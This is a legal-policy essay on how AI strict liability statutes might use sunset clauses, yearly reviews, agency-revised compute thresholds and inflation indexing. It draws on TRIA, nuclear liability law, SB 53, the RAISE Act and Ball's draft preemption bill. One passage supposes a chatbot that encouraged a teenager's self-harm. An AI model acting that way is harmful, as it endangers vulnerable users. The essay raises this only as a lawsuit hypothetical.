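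Congress has started early this time on extending the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373–15 for a seven-year extension that would also, starting in 2029, raise the losses needed to certify an attack from $5 million to $10 million (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). An insurers' association welcomed the early vote because it would avoid the confusion of waiting until 2027 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions last seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). If the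 two chambers don't agree on one text before this Congress ends in January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

### Who would fight for renewal?

Supporters of a sunset can fairly say that renewals have improved the nuclear law. Congress used the 1975 renewal to add the shared payments, and the 1988 renewal to raise the maximum each reactor could owe from $5 million to $63 million. Congress could demand these changes because the operators wanted the law to continue.

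Insurers, banks and building owners lobby for the terrorism insurance program, and the nuclear industry lobbies for its liability limit. Strict liability for AI would have no such constituency, because the people who would benefit most are future victims, who don't yet know who they are. A sunset clause would let developers end the law by blocking a renewal bill instead of having to get a repeal passed. If the statute also capped damages, developers would have a reason to support renewal, since they could lose the cap. A legislature that adopts both a sunset and a cap should make the cap expire with the liability, so that developers can't keep the cap after the liability ends.

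A sunset may also force a decision before there is any evidence. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, a five-year law has a 90% chance of expiring without one. Opponents would call the law unnecessary and supporters would say it had worked, and neither side could prove its claim. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the House terrorism bill, said the program had never had a claim, yet the House renewed it by a huge majority. A liability law that the industry opposed might not be renewed so easily.

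### Reviews and revised thresholds

A legislature can update a law's outdated numbers without letting the whole law expire. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first report to the Legislature due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both would be good criteria for a liability statute, since a victim has to prove that the defendant is covered. The review doesn't include the law's figures for deaths and property damage.

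California's department can only make recommendations. According to Gluck, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definitions by rule, but the final law dropped that power. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official State of California listing, gives no end date for the yearly reports, so the Legislature could receive them for decades without acting on any.

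New York's review is broader. From January 1, 2028, an office within the Department of Financial Services must report each year on safety incidents and recommend updates to the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's text also lets the office write rules to "implement" the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats this as a major difference from California. But the power to implement a statute normally doesn't include rewriting its definitions, so the office probably couldn't change the 10²⁶ threshold by itself.

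The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act goes furthest, as it would require the head of its new agency to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by September 1 each year and correct any that had become inadequate. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the agency should also have to relax thresholds that are no longer necessary. To limit the industry's influence, the act would bar anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from senior posts, and bar senior officials from lobbying for three years after they left.

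Automatic indexing, the fourth option, changes a number by formula and works well for dollar amounts. Without it, ten years of 3% inflation would reduce the ARCH Act's $1 billion property threshold to about $744 million in today's dollars, making it easier to meet. The Act's $5 million cap on penalties would lose value at the same rate. Nuclear law already requires the regulator to adjust each reactor's maximum payment for inflation at least every five years.

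Indexing a compute threshold works badly because nobody knows how fast training is becoming more efficient. Suppose a statute divides its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by three each year, which lowers it to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years. If efficiency actually improves 6-fold a year, the threshold will by then be 32 times too high to cover a model as capable as those it first covered. If efficiency improves 2-fold a year, the threshold will be almost 8 times too low and will cover many models far from the frontier.

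| Method | Predictability | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunset | High until the last few years, then very low | Intense before each expiry; opponents need only delay |
| Review and report | High, because nothing changes without a new law | Light during the review, heavier if a bill follows |
| Agency can revise thresholds | Depends on how much notice it must give | Constant, and mostly out of public view |
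| Automatic indexing | Highest | Mostly one fight, over the formula |

A strict liability statute would probably work best if it indexed sums of money, let an agency revise the compute threshold, and had no sunset clause. The agency's new threshold could take effect after a year unless the legislature passed a law rejecting it. The statute should specify which models the new threshold covers. If the agency lowers it to 10²⁵ in 2030, a company that released a 5 × 10²⁵ model in 2029 needs to know whether it will be strictly liable for harm in 2032. Covering that harm would be reasonable if the company still runs the model, because it has had a year to buy insurance or withdraw the model. It would be harsher on a company that had published the weights and could not recall them.

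### A time limit on state regulation

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, proposes a three-year "learning period" during which states could not adopt or enforce certain new obligations on AI developers. The restriction, which would expire at the end of that period, covers algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health, and applies only where a state law regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models.

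Under this draft, states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing, so the companies that benefit from the pause would have to persuade Congress to renew it. That is a more sensible use of a sunset than an expiry date on victims' rights, because developers can afford to lobby for an extension.

Ball's draft leaves ordinary liability in place. A separate section with no expiry date directs courts hearing common law claims to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it when the harm occurred. The section creates no new claim or defence, and it applies to claims that arise after enactment, even if the developer released the model earlier.

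The pause probably wouldn't block the ARCH Act, because catastrophic harm isn't one of the four subjects. It is more likely to block H 8052. If a teenager's family sued under that bill over a chatbot that had encouraged self-harm, the developer could argue that the bill imposed a new obligation about mental health. The family would reply that a duty to pay damages doesn't regulate how anyone trains or releases a model. The developer could reasonably answer that changing how companies train and release models is one of the main purposes of strict liability.

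The draft also leaves unclear whether such a claim can proceed after the three-year pause ends. If the chatbot injured the teenager in the second year, Rhode Island might argue that it could enforce its law in the fourth, while the developer would argue that Congress had protected everything it did during the pause. Congress could resolve this by specifying whether states may later impose liability for harm that occurred during the pause.
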